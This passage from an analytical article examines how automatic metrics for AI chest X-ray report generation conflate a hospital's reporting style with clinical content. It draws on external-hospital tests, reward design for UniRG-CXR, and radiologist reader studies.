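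The experiment isn't a clean test of style, because the prompts differed in other small ways and disease labels don't capture details such as the size of a finding. Five examples also contain far less information about a hospital's conventions than thousands of training reports. Still, RadGraph-F1 rose by 0.02 with five unrelated reports, so it is hard to treat a gain of that size after fine-tuning as evidence of better image reading.

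Imitating a style doesn't always raise the score, though, because a report can sound right to a person without using the exact phrases in the reference. The two-step system in *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting* (Yan et al., 2023) imitated radiologists' reports convincingly, but according to Li and colleagues, its scores on standard text metrics didn't improve.

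Developers could use a two-step system like this to run the missing experiment. They could extract the findings from the old model's reports and from the fine-tuned model's reports, then have the same writer put both sets into both styles. That would supply all four scores needed to divide the gain between content and style. They would have to check that extraction didn't lose findings, because any loss would appear in the result as a change in content.

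### Scoring against several references

For comparing models in general, Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each one against several clinically equivalent references and publishing how much the scores and rankings vary. This is meant to ensure that a favourable conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary way of writing the reference, though they don't expect a model to get the same score against every reference.

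The same method can test a gain. The scores below are invented.

| References | Old model | Fine-tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in the hospital's style | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Different terminology | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Headings for each body region | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Condensed normal findings | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

A developer could report a gain of 0.04 to 0.10 instead of just 0.10. The fine-tuned model is ahead in every row, so its lead doesn't depend on the hospital's exact conventions. But even the smallest gain may not measure content alone. It would be too low if the old model happens to condense normal findings itself, since the last row would then favour its style, and too high if fine-tuning taught the new model habits that also suit the rewritten references.

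All 12 rewrites of a report repeat any mistake in the original, so they aren't equivalent to readings by several radiologists. The method also requires many calls to a language model, and o3 is a closed model, so other groups may not be able to reproduce the rewrites exactly. Jeong and colleagues have released their code and 120 of the radiologist-checked pairs from MIMIC-CXR. These pairs are enough to test a new metric's sensitivity to style but too few to compare models with small differences between them.

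Banerjee and colleagues suggest rewriting both the references and the models' reports into one common style before scoring. This takes less work, since each text needs only one rewrite, and the better average correlations with standardised references give it some support. However, the rewriter might resolve a contradiction in a model's report or replace a strange phrase with a sensible one, and the model would get credit for the correction.

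Local references are the right choice if a hospital wants to know how well a model would fit into its own work. Following local conventions may be part of what makes a report good there, and a radiologist would have to edit drafts that didn't follow them. Jeong and colleagues also note that a test of fine detail needs detailed references, because "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality" can't be used to check what a model writes about each part of the lung. In both cases, the developer has a reason to choose the reference style before seeing the scores. A high score against one hospital's references is then good evidence of how the model would do at that hospital, but it doesn't show how the model would do elsewhere.

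## Testing report models at hospitals that supplied no training data

If fine-tuning has taught a model only one hospital's style, the model's advantage should disappear at another hospital. Developers can check this with an external test, which uses data from a hospital that supplied no training data. A fine-tuned model that stays ahead there has probably learned more than local phrasing. If it falls behind, the cause is harder to identify, because hospitals differ in their patients and equipment as well as their writing habits.

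### Four collections of chest X-rays

Much of this research uses four American collections of chest X-rays with reports. A study is one exam, which can include several images.

| Collection | Source | Size | Notable feature of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One hospital in Boston | 227,835 studies | Many comparisons with earlier scans |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 187,711 studies | Unusual layout when both sections count |
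| IU X-ray | Indiana University | 7,470 images | Mostly normal findings |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in three health systems | 160,000 studies | Short, with uniform sections |

The last collection, *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025), is the only one with reports from many institutions. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide every report into four sections and removed cases with missing sections, so a model trained on this collection is trained on the wording of many hospitals but only one layout. The Findings average about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the Impression about 11.

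Layout can have a large effect on scores. On the *ReXrank* leaderboard, a model trained only on CheXpert Plus had a BERTScore of 0.34 on that collection's Findings, but only 0.02 when the test covered the Findings and the Impression together. The other five models that wrote both sections scored 0.01 or less on the combined test. The first model's SembScore, which compares the disease labels that CheXbert extracts from the generated and reference reports, was 0.38 in both tests. The two tests probably cover different cases, but a mismatch in layout is a more likely reason that text similarity almost vanished while label agreement stayed the same.

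### Why scores change at a new hospital

At least five things can change between hospitals:

- The patients may be sicker or older.
- The scanners may produce images that look different.
- Some diseases may be more common, which changes how often a stock normal sentence is true.
- The model may receive less context, such as the reason for the exam.
- The radiologists may follow other reporting conventions.

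A model can score higher on reports from an external hospital than on reports from the hospital that supplied its training data. MedVersa learned to write reports from MIMIC-CXR alone, but *ReXrank* gives it 1.10 on the Findings sections of MIMIC-CXR and 1.46 on those of IU X-ray. These scores are reciprocals of RadCliQ, so higher is better. IU X-ray's reports are probably easier to match because so many of their sentences describe normal findings.

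*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) compares Med-Gemini with a model that lacks its fine-tuning, which is a useful control. Both models were asked whether X-rays from Stanford showed each of five conditions, a task that involves no report writing. Med-Gemini's training had included MIMIC-CXR but not these X-rays.

| Model | F1 on MIMIC-CXR | F1 on CheXpert (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
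| Gemini Ultra, without medical fine-tuning | 86.8 | 42.6 |
| Med-Gemini | 90.7 | 48.3 |

Med-Gemini's score was 42.4 points lower at Stanford than on MIMIC-CXR, but Gemini Ultra's was 44.2 points lower, so Med-Gemini's lead was slightly larger at Stanford. Med-Gemini's drop therefore doesn't by itself show a failure to generalise. The labelling rules also differed. On MIMIC-CXR, the researchers used labels that radiologists had partly corrected, and left out conditions with an uncertain or missing label. On CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, they counted a condition as absent if the report didn't mention it. Gemini Ultra is an imperfect control because Med-Gemini was fine-tuned from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

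*ChatRadio-Valuer* (2023), an older study, allows a similar comparison for written text. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-Chat-7B, a general language model, on CT and MRI reports from one hospital in Changsha, China, and tested it on reports from that hospital and five others in China. The model wrote the Impression from the written findings, so it never had to read an image. The table shows ROUGE-L before and after fine-tuning.

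| Body region | Home, before | Home, after | Outside, before | Outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.202 | 0.519 | 0.178 | 0.461 |
| Abdomen | 0.209 | 0.514 | 0.017 | 0.064 |
| Muscles and bones | 0.251 | 0.449 | 0.007 | 0.083 |
| Head | 0.121 | 0.283 | 0.115 | 0.213 |
| Face and neck | 0.115 | 0.340 | 0.035 | 0.078 |

For chest reports, the gain was nearly as large at the outside hospital (0.283) as at the hospital that supplied the training data (0.316). For abdominal reports, the gain at the outside hospital was less than a sixth of the gain at the training hospital. But the original model also scored very low at the outside abdominal hospital, although it had trained on neither hospital's reports, so something about the outside hospital's references seems to make them hard for any model to match. At the outside hospital that supplied the muscle and bone reports, GPT-4 got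 a ROUGE-L of exactly zero, compared with 0.25 on the same body region at the training hospital. A mismatch in format explains that zero more plausibly than a complete lack of correct conclusions.

Zhong and colleagues describe their results as strong generalisation across institutions. The chest result supports this, but the others are hard to interpret because each outside hospital supplied reports on only one body region. It is unclear whether chest reports from the hospital that supplied abdominal reports would have been just as hard to match.

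### Metrics built on American reports

A metric can also stop working at a new hospital. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, the Google researchers tested Med-Gemini on 300 X-rays from IND1, a private Indian dataset from five centres of one large hospital group. They declined to compute automatic metrics for these reports because, they said, metrics such as RadGraph-F1 were trained on MIMIC-CXR to assess "US-style" reports and couldn't handle the Indian format. If the metric's extractor doesn't recognise a finding in the reference report, a model can't get credit for reporting it.

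Instead, radiologists compared each AI report with the original without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of AI reports they judged favourably.

| Judgement | MIMIC-CXR | IND1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the original, normal X-rays | 57% | 96% |
| At least as good as the original, abnormal X-rays | 43% | 65% |
| Clinically acceptable, all X-rays | 72% | 88% |

Google's later MedGemma report gives the 72% figure as 73%. The model did better at the hospitals that had supplied no training data, but not necessarily because it read Indian X-rays more accurately. Most of these judgements also depend on the original report, and a brief or incomplete original is easier to match. The cases may also have been simpler. But a low RadGraph-F1 on IND1 would have suggested a failure that the radiologists didn't see.

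Scores based on disease labels can also be biased, because software has to extract the labels from the same text. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a paper on a clinical X-ray system, compares the widely used CheXpert labeller with the developers' own, which is built on DeepSeek, a large language model. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the CheXpert labeller's F1 was 0.12 and the DeepSeek labeller's was 0.95. A report model could describe this finding correctly and still score poorly because of labeller errors.

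This makes some very low external scores almost impossible to interpret. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tests models on 22 exams from a hospital in Dalian, China. CheXbert-F1 was 0.099 for the base model, 0.071 for the full new system and 0.049 for the new system without retrieval. The scores may be low because the models misread the X-rays or because the labeller mislabelled the reports. With only 22 exams, even the order of the three scores could be due to chance.

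### UniRG-CXR and its reward

In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) argue that RL can overcome these problems. Their model is called UniRG-CXR. They believe SFT makes a model copy the phrasing of its training hospitals, while their method "moves beyond dataset-specific reporting conventions".

They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, and gave it three passes of SFT on the training data from all four collections. In the RL stage, the model writes 16 reports for each X-ray and learns from how their scores compare. In the first step, the reward is

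R = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph-F1

with weights taken from RadCliQ. The second step adds CheXprompt, an LLM judge that counts a report's clinical errors relative to the reference. With n errors, this part of the reward is 1/(n + 1), so a report gets 1 for no errors, 0.5 for one and 0.25 for three. It has a weight of 0.5, and a penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first step. Liu and colleagues also list BLEU among the rewards, but the formula for the first step gives it no weight.

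Every part of this reward compares the output with a hospital's own report. BERTScore and RadGraph-F1 make up three quarters of the first step's reward, and both gave higher scores when styles matched at all six hospitals in the rewriting experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. The reward therefore encourages both correct findings and local style, as SFT does, though in different proportions.

An experiment on MIMIC-CXR compares the two kinds of training.

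| Training | RadGraph-F1 | SembScore | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 0.242 | 0.625 |
| SFT | 0.236 | 0.426 | 0.962 |
| RL | 0.198 | 0.435 | 0.950 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.267 | 0.478 | 1.110 |

SFT and RL led to nearly the same agreement on disease labels, but SFT led to a higher RadGraph-F1. Liu and colleagues think this is because RadGraph-F1 is more sensitive to specific wording, which SFT teaches more directly. They write that SFT first teaches the "dataset-specific lexical structure" and that RL then refines it, which would mean the final model builds on local style. But adding RL to SFT also raised label agreement by 0.052 (last row), which suggests some improvement in content.

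They also tried RL with a general LLM judge as the reward. The resulting model scored 0.77 on 1/RadCliQ, compared with 1.23 for UniRG-CXR, and they take this as support for their own reward. But UniRG-CXR was trained on three of the metrics that make up RadCliQ, so it would be expected to score better.

### UniRG-CXR at unseen hospitals

For the external tests, Liu and colleagues trained a version without the Indiana reports and evaluated it on IU X-ray and on a proprietary set of 11,815 studies from other American facilities.

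| Model | RadGraph-F1, IU X-ray | SembScore, IU X-ray | RadGraph-F1, proprietary | SembScore, proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 28.8 | 66.0 | 19.5 | 52.4 |
| MedGemma | 24.5 | 61.2 | 15.4 | 45.5 |
| MedVersa | 23.8 | 61.4 | 15.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 23.2 | 54.1 | 12.4 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 55.1 | 13.5 | 41.9 |

UniRG-CXR was significantly ahead on every metric. On IU X-ray, it scored 2.01 on 1/RadCliQ, and the next best model scored 1.48. This 36% lead looks larger than it is, because the reciprocal rises steeply as RadCliQ approaches zero. The lead was 18% on RadGraph-F1 and 8% on SembScore.

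Both test sets were new to UniRG-CXR, but its RadGraph-F1 was 9.4 points lower on the proprietary set than on IU X-ray. The other four models' scores fell by 8 to 11 points. The choice of test hospital therefore mattered more than the choice of model, and a single external score is hard to interpret without other models' scores on the same cases.

The results show that UniRG-CXR's lead extends beyond the hospitals it trained on, but they are weaker evidence that the lead doesn't depend on reporting conventions. Both test sets are American, and the training data included reports from ReXGradient-160K's 79 American sites, so many of the test hospitals' conventions may already have appeared in training. MedVersa had learned to write reports from one hospital's data, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o are general-purpose models that nobody had adapted to the style of the test reports. MedGemma's score depends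 heavily on which checkpoint developers use. Part of UniRG-CXR's lead could come from training on the usual style of American reports.

The most direct test of the claim would compare the model after SFT alone with the model after SFT and RL at the unseen hospitals. If RL reduces dependence on style, its advantage over SFT should be larger there than where the training data came from. Liu and colleagues compared the two models only on MIMIC-CXR.

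Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the model uses the image. For patients with an earlier exam in MIMIC-CXR, they scored a baseline that copies the previous report. At a patient's second exam, its 1/RadCliQ was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for MedGemma, 0.90 for GPT-5 and 1.36 for UniRG-CXR. A copied report is already in the hospital's style, so style alone can't easily explain UniRG-CXR's large lead over it. MedGemma and GPT-5 may have read the new image better than their small leads suggest, because being less familiar with the hospital's style would lower their scores.

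### Counting UniRG-CXR's errors

CheXprompt also favours UniRG-CXR. The table shows the share of reports with few or many errors, as counted by GPT-4.

| Model | At most one error | Four or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 21.3% | 14.8% |
| MedVersa | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| MedGemma | 3.1% | 43.5% |

These are large differences, but UniRG-CXR is the only one of the three that trained with CheXprompt as a reward.

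Four radiologists, two from the United States and one each from Canada and India, read the models' reports alongside the X-rays. They rated the reports from 1 to 5 and counted errors.

| Model | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | All errors | Significant false statements | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
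| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR made about a third fewer clinically significant false statements than MedVersa, the next best model on that measure. This is the strongest evidence that its reports have better content. The radiologists agreed moderately with each other, with an average correlation of 0.54.

On both unseen test sets, GPT-5 scored below MedGemma and MedVersa on every reference-based metric. But the radiologists gave it a higher overall rating than either and found fewer errors in its reports, though they rated its factual accuracy lowest. They read different cases from those in the external tests, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that reference-based metrics underrate models that don't write in the local style.

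The radiologists' cases came from CheXpert Plus, which had supplied training data for UniRG-CXR, so this wasn't an external test. The radiologists also didn't read reports from the SFT-only model. Their ratings support the claim that UniRG-CXR is more accurate than its rivals on Stanford's X-rays, but they can't show that RL made it less dependent on any hospital's conventions.

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

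Some conventional phrases in radiology reports become false when a model copies them. A radiologist who has last month's X-ray can truthfully write that the heart size is "unchanged". A model that receives only today's X-ray has nothing to compare it with, but it may have learned to write "unchanged" because the word is common in reports.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that can refer to an earlier scan, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior", and found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This somewhat overstates the number of comparisons, because "change" can also describe a lasting condition, as in "emphysematous change". A similar search in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found invented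 references to earlier reports in 43.0% of a model's output.

Metrics that compare texts can reward this habit. If the reference contains "heart size is unchanged", a model that guesses the same phrase gets full credit for it. The guess will often match in a collection with so many follow-up exams, but less often at a hospital where most patients are having their first X-ray. Part of a lower external score could therefore come from a habit that raised the score at the training hospital.

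Ramesh and colleagues trained a classifier to delete mentions of earlier scans and applied it to the MIMIC-CXR reports. They then retrained a system that selects reports or sentences from a collection instead of writing new ones. A radiologist and two medical students edited the test reports to remove the same kind of mention. In the setting with the best BERTScore, BERTScore rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351 and RadGraph-F1 rose from 0.1045 to 0.1056. These gains are small and don't clearly come from better content. The editing made the test reports more like the retrained system's output, so part of the gain may come from a closer match in writing convention.

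Removing a comparison can also remove a finding. A reader can't tell from "Heart size is stable" whether the heart is large or normal, so the human editors had to replace such phrases with a description of the heart's current state. The 2023 study took a cruder approach and deleted from its training data whole sentences that mentioned earlier reports. This reduced invented references to earlier reports by 99.8% but lowered F1 on disease labels by 4.0%, probably because the deleted sentences contained useful examples of disease. A developer who looked only at label F1 would have rejected a change that removed nearly all of these false statements.

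The alternative is to make the comparisons true by giving the model the earlier X-ray and report, as Liu and colleagues do when these exist. An external test must then supply them too, or the model's score may fall simply because it has less information.

### Two training sites and two test sites

To separate these causes, developers can fine-tune two copies of the same model, one at hospital A and one at hospital B, and test both copies at both hospitals. *ReXrank* includes three pairs of models that come close to this design. The models in each pair share an architecture but were trained on different collections. The table compares the model trained on the test collection ("local") with its partner ("other").

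| Architecture | Test set | RadGraph-F1, local | RadGraph-F1, other | SembScore, local | SembScore, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | IU X-ray | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CvT2DistilGPT2 | MIMIC-CXR | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| VLCI | IU X-ray | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| VLCI | MIMIC-CXR | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| CheXpertPlus | CheXpert Plus | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
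| CheXpertPlus | MIMIC-CXR | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Local training led to a higher RadGraph-F1 in all six comparisons and to better label agreement in five. The benefit is therefore probably not only in phrasing, although labels also reflect which conditions a hospital's radiologists choose to mention. In the exception, shown in the first row, the model trained in Indiana had the higher RadGraph-F1 against the Indiana references, but the model trained in Boston agreed with them better on disease labels. A likely reason is that the Boston model learned more about X-rays from its much larger training collection, while the Indiana model learned the local style.

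Testing at a third hospital can show whether a model's advantage is limited to the hospital that supplied its training data. The VLCI model trained on Indiana data led the other VLCI model on RadGraph-F1 by 0.07 in Indiana and by 0.09 on ReXGradient, which supplied training data for neither. Its lead in Indiana may therefore have little to do with Indiana's style, unless the ReXGradient reports resemble Indiana's. The Indiana-trained CvT2DistilGPT2 model led the other CvT2DistilGPT2 model by 0.06 in Indiana but was 0.01 behind it on ReXGradient, as one would expect if its advantage was local.

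In all of these tests, the references follow the test hospital's convention, so patients and convention still change together. Separating their effects requires two references for each X-ray, one in each hospital's convention. The scores below are invented.

| Patients | Convention of the references | Model trained at A | Model trained at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| A | B | 0.24 | 0.27 |
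| B | A | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| B | B | 0.18 | 0.29 |

An ordinary external test of the model trained at A would compare the first and last rows, where its score falls from 0.30 to 0.18. The middle rows let us split this 0.12 drop by cause. Changing only the convention lowers the score by 0.06 for A's patients and by 0.07 for B's. Changing the patients, and with them the scanners and diseases, accounts for the remaining 0.05 to 0.06.

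The table also shows what local training contributes. For B's patients, the model trained at B leads by 0.11 when the references follow B's convention but trails by 0.03 when they follow A's. If a familiar convention helps both models equally, it adds 0.07 to each model's score, and the model trained at B has an advantage of 0.04 that doesn't depend on convention. That advantage could come from better image reading or from knowing which diseases are common at B. Scoring the original model in every row as well would show how much each model gained from fine-tuning.

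The references are the hard part, because a language model can't expand a terse report without inventing details. Radiologists from each hospital could instead report the other hospital's X-rays, which would avoid this problem but add disagreements about what the images show. Developers would also have to give the models the same context at both hospitals and compare groups of patients with similar rates of disease.

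ReXGradient-160K would be a practical place to start, because it records the institution and the scanner's manufacturer for each exam. According to *ReXVQA* (2025), a set of test questions built from the same source, each manufacturer's equipment appears in all the hospital systems. Developers could therefore compare wording and completeness between hospitals whose scanners come from the same company, but they would need the original reports to compare layout.

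## What radiologists' readings and clinical use show

A radiologist who compares a report with the X-ray can also catch errors in the original report used as the reference. In one case from *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), the original report described an enlarged heart, while Google's model Flamingo-CXR called the heart's size "top normal", or borderline. On inspection the model was right, but a metric that compares its report with the original would penalize it for the difference.

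An expert's rating of a report can depend partly on style, even when the expert has the image, because nobody can read the findings without reading the prose. The expert may recognise a model's phrasing, prefer the conventions of their own hospital or simply like a report that is easy to follow.

### Flamingo-CXR in the United States and India

Tanno and colleagues built Flamingo-CXR by fine-tuning a general vision-language model on MIMIC-CXR and IND1, the private Indian dataset that Google also used to test Med-Gemini. They recruited 16 certified radiologists in India to read reports on 304 American and 250 Indian cases, most of them abnormal. Two radiologists assessed each report.

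The readers had two tasks. In one, they saw an X-ray with an AI report and the original report in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose the more useful one or judged them equivalent. In the other, they saw a single report and marked every passage they disagreed with. For each mark, they gave a reason (wrong finding, location or severity), decided whether the error was clinically significant and wrote a replacement.

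| | MIMIC-CXR (US) | IND1 (India) |
|---|---|---|
| AI report at least as good as the original, all cases | 43% | 60% |
| Errors per abnormal case, AI report | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Errors per abnormal case, original | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Clinically significant errors per abnormal case, AI report | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Clinically significant errors per abnormal case, original | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The AI reports did better on the Indian cases, and the error counts suggest that much of the difference was in content. The AI reports had about three times as many errors as the originals on abnormal American cases, but slightly fewer on abnormal Indian cases. Tanno and colleagues note that the original reports from Boston are more detailed and less templated, which makes them harder to reproduce.

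The readers' familiarity with Indian reports doesn't clearly explain the result. Flamingo-CXR had trained on both collections, so the two reports in a pair probably followed similar conventions, and a preference for Indian conventions would have affected both. But the readers all came from one country, so the 2023 study can't show whether American radiologists would have judged the same pairs differently.

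The error counts were affected by one reporting convention, comparing the current X-ray with an earlier scan. The readers had only the current X-ray, so they could mark such a comparison as a wrong finding. The radiologists who wrote the original reports had access to earlier scans, so their comparisons may have been correct, but Flamingo-CXR had no earlier scans. Wrong findings made up 0.27 of the 0.41 errors per abnormal American case, but the published counts don't separate these comparisons from other mistakes.

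The two tasks also gave noticeably different results for the abnormal Indian cases. Readers preferred the original report a little under half the time, but the AI reports averaged only 0.12 marked errors each, so at most 12% of them contained one. Most of the preferences for the original must therefore have had some other cause, possibly style or missing findings. Readers marked errors by selecting a passage, so they had nothing to select when a report left out a finding.

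Tanno and colleagues also used the readers' replacements to correct the AI reports, and had other readers compare the corrected versions with the originals. Among cases that needed corrections, the share in which at least one of the two readers rated the AI report as equal or better rose from 63% to 80% for the Indian cases and from 54% to 66% for the American ones. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so most of this rise probably came from content. But some readers had replaced a whole sentence with a single word, such as "Cardiomegaly", which made the report more accurate but less natural. Tanno and colleagues mention this as one reason the corrected reports didn't do even better.

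### CXRMate-2's scores and its readers

*Toward Clinically Acceptable Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) presents CXRMate-2, a newer model trained with reinforcement learning. The reward combined several measures of how closely a generated report matched the radiologist's in meaning. On MIMIC-CXR, CXRMate-2 scored 11.2% higher than MedGemma 1.5 4B on GREEN and 24.4% higher on RadGraph-XL, a newer version of the RadGraph score.

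Three consultant radiologists then compared CXRMate-2's reports with the originals for 120 MIMIC-CXR studies, in random order and without knowing the source. They judged the generated report equal or better in 45% of ratings. When they preferred the original, it was mainly for its higher recall. They often preferred the generated reports for readability.

So CXRMate-2's writing helped it with these radiologists, and its missed findings counted against it. If they had judged content alone, they might have found fewer than 45% of its reports acceptable. A metric score 24.4% higher than another model's does not show either effect.

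The readings don't test the metric gains directly, because the radiologists never saw MedGemma 1.5's reports. CXRMate-2 may well detect more than MedGemma does and still miss more than a radiologist. The developers found no significant difference in preference for seven of eight findings, but they compared only generated reports that readers had already rated acceptable, so this is weak evidence of equal quality.

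The 45% is close to Flamingo-CXR's 43% on the same collection three years earlier. Report models may still have improved in that time, because the two figures aren't directly comparable: the readers were different, and about nine tenths of Flamingo-CXR's American cases were abnormal.

### Whether readers can tell who wrote a report

The radiologist who reviewed MedGemma's reports knew which ones came from the AI. Tanno's group and the CXRMate-2 team hid this from their readers, but a reader may still guess. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists scored 40 AI-generated and 60 original reports on liver MRI scans without knowing the source of each report or the proportion of AI reports. They accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, compared with 95% and 100% of the originals. They reported no systematic strategy for spotting AI reports, which is some reassurance, but a familiar phrase can influence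 a rating even without such a strategy.

Asking readers to guess which report an AI wrote is a stronger check. In Yan and colleagues' *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting*, three physicians each looked at 23 sets of four reports, three written by the same radiologist and one by an AI system in that radiologist's style. The physicians picked out the AI report in 14 of 69 attempts (20.3%), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

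Li and colleagues' figure of over 75% comes from this result. Someone guessing at random would also miss the AI report in 75% of cases, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The result is still good for the AI system, although 69 attempts by three people are too few to rule out a slight ability to recognise its reports. The physicians were asked to spot the AI's writing, so their failure isn't evidence that its findings were correct.

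Readers may also react to conventions when they compare reports written by people. 2 Minute Medicine's *Generative artificial intelligence comparable in terms of clinical accuracy and report quality* summarises a study in which six emergency physicians rated reports by the hospital's radiologists, an AI model and teleradiologists, who read scans remotely. The average ratings were 3.34, 3.22 and 2.74, respectively. The three sources didn't differ significantly in how often their reports were free of clinical discrepancies, so something else, such as less detail or an unfamiliar format, probably lowered the teleradiologists' ratings. The physicians rated quality and accuracy together, so the ratings don't show the cause.

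The definition of an acceptable report also affects how much style counts. ReachMD, a medical news site, describes a study in which seven thoracic radiologists assessed reports on X-rays from 1,539 people. The AI reports were about as acceptable as the radiologists' reports if minor revisions were allowed, but not if a report had to be usable unchanged. Under the stricter rule, a report fails whether the reader rewords a phrase to suit their own habits or corrects a missed fracture.

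### Changing the style and keeping the findings

In the two-step system by Yan and colleagues, one model lists the findings as RadGraph terms, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then writes a report from that list, imitating up to ten example reports. Changing the number of examples varies the style while the list stays the same.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 received no image, only the list of findings extracted from the reference report. Without examples, it scored 0.722 on RadGraph-F1, losing more than a quarter of the possible score even though it had the radiologist's own findings. GPT-3.5 may have dropped some findings, and the extractor may have misread others, but none of the loss came from misreading an X-ray. Giving GPT-3.5 ten examples raised BLEU by 20.2% and BERTScore by 15.7%.

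In the other experiment, the list came from the image. The table compares the two-step system with a model of the same design trained to write full reports directly.

| System | BLEU | BERTScore | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, trained on full reports | 0.184 | 0.378 | 0.186 | 0.352 |
| Two steps, no examples | 0.162 | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.394 |
| Two steps, ten examples | 0.180 | 0.357 | 0.224 | 0.390 |

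With the findings held fixed, adding ten examples to the prompt raised BLEU by 11% but improved neither clinical score. This is a gain in style, though it didn't come from fine-tuning. The direct model still had the highest BLEU.

The separation of content from style isn't complete, because Yan and colleagues count every extracted term as content. Their lists keep the radiologists' wording and the normal structures the radiologists chose to mention, so the first model also learns some of the hospital's reporting conventions. This may explain why the examples didn't raise RadGraph-F1 here, while five examples did in the experiment by Gulluk and colleagues, where the models generated terms without such a list.

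Jonske, Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fine-grained Segmentation-assisted Report Generation*, also found that a model can have lower text scores than other systems but higher clinical scores. They gave a report model outlines of organs and abnormalities as extra input. Its ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR was 0.20, compared with 0.29 and 0.28 for two earlier systems, but its F1 on disease labels was 0.41, compared with 0.35 for both. They took the earlier systems' scores from published papers, so the comparison is approximate. They also had a clinician look at 300 samples to check that the reports were readable and clinically possible despite the low text scores, a sensible step that few metric comparisons include.

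In *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, Sun, Leong and Li (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 8B to write the Impression from the written Findings, without holding the content fixed. They used 500 reports from the University of Chicago and prompts for different styles. ROUGE rose from 0.385 to 0.420. Factual consistency, a separate model's estimate of whether the Findings support the Impression, fell from 0.68 to 0.612, although they present their method as improving it. The averages cover only ten reports, so neither change is reliable.

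Two radiologists also compared 200 of the personalised impressions with the originals. They agreed that 145 were equally accurate, 14 were better and 30 were worse, and they disagreed on the other 11. Sun and colleagues count ties as successes, which gives a success rate of 79.5%, but the radiologists preferred the original about twice as often as the personalised version. Nobody rated the model's impressions from before personalisation, so these ratings can't show what personalisation added.

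Li and colleagues also left content free to change when they fine-tuned MedGemma on Stanford reports. They acknowledge that clinical metrics would be needed to determine whether the new style preserves the findings. Of these projects, only Yan and colleagues' shows how much a score can rise when the list of findings stays the same.

### Drafts in a working hospital

Style has practical value for the radiologist who has to sign the report, because a draft in familiar wording should need less editing. This is a reason for evaluators not to treat style only as a nuisance to remove.

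Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, tested AI-drafted reports during normal work at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system. They trained their model on the institution's own X-rays and reports. Its input included the X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the exam and the name of the radiologist who would read it. The model could therefore learn the habits of the institution and of individual radiologists.

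The draft appeared in the radiologists' usual reporting software within seconds. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before using the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds.

For the median chest X-ray, the number of words radiologists added, removed or replaced was 31% of the draft's length. For other body parts it was 63%, yet the time saved didn't differ significantly between the two groups. A draft can apparently save time even when the radiologist rewrites much of it.

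Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the final reports without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had used a draft. They rated clinical accuracy and text quality separately, and neither rating differed significantly between reports written with and without a draft (P = 0.41 and P = 0.06). Corrections to signed reports were similarly rare, with 16 before the model was introduced and 17 after.

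These ratings are for reports that a radiologist had already corrected, so they don't show how accurate the drafts were. A separate analysis of urgent pneumothorax gives some idea of that. The system that screened the drafts flagged 24 of the 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent alert. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft said there was no significant pneumothorax. Such a sentence fits the house style and may be easy to overlook when editing.

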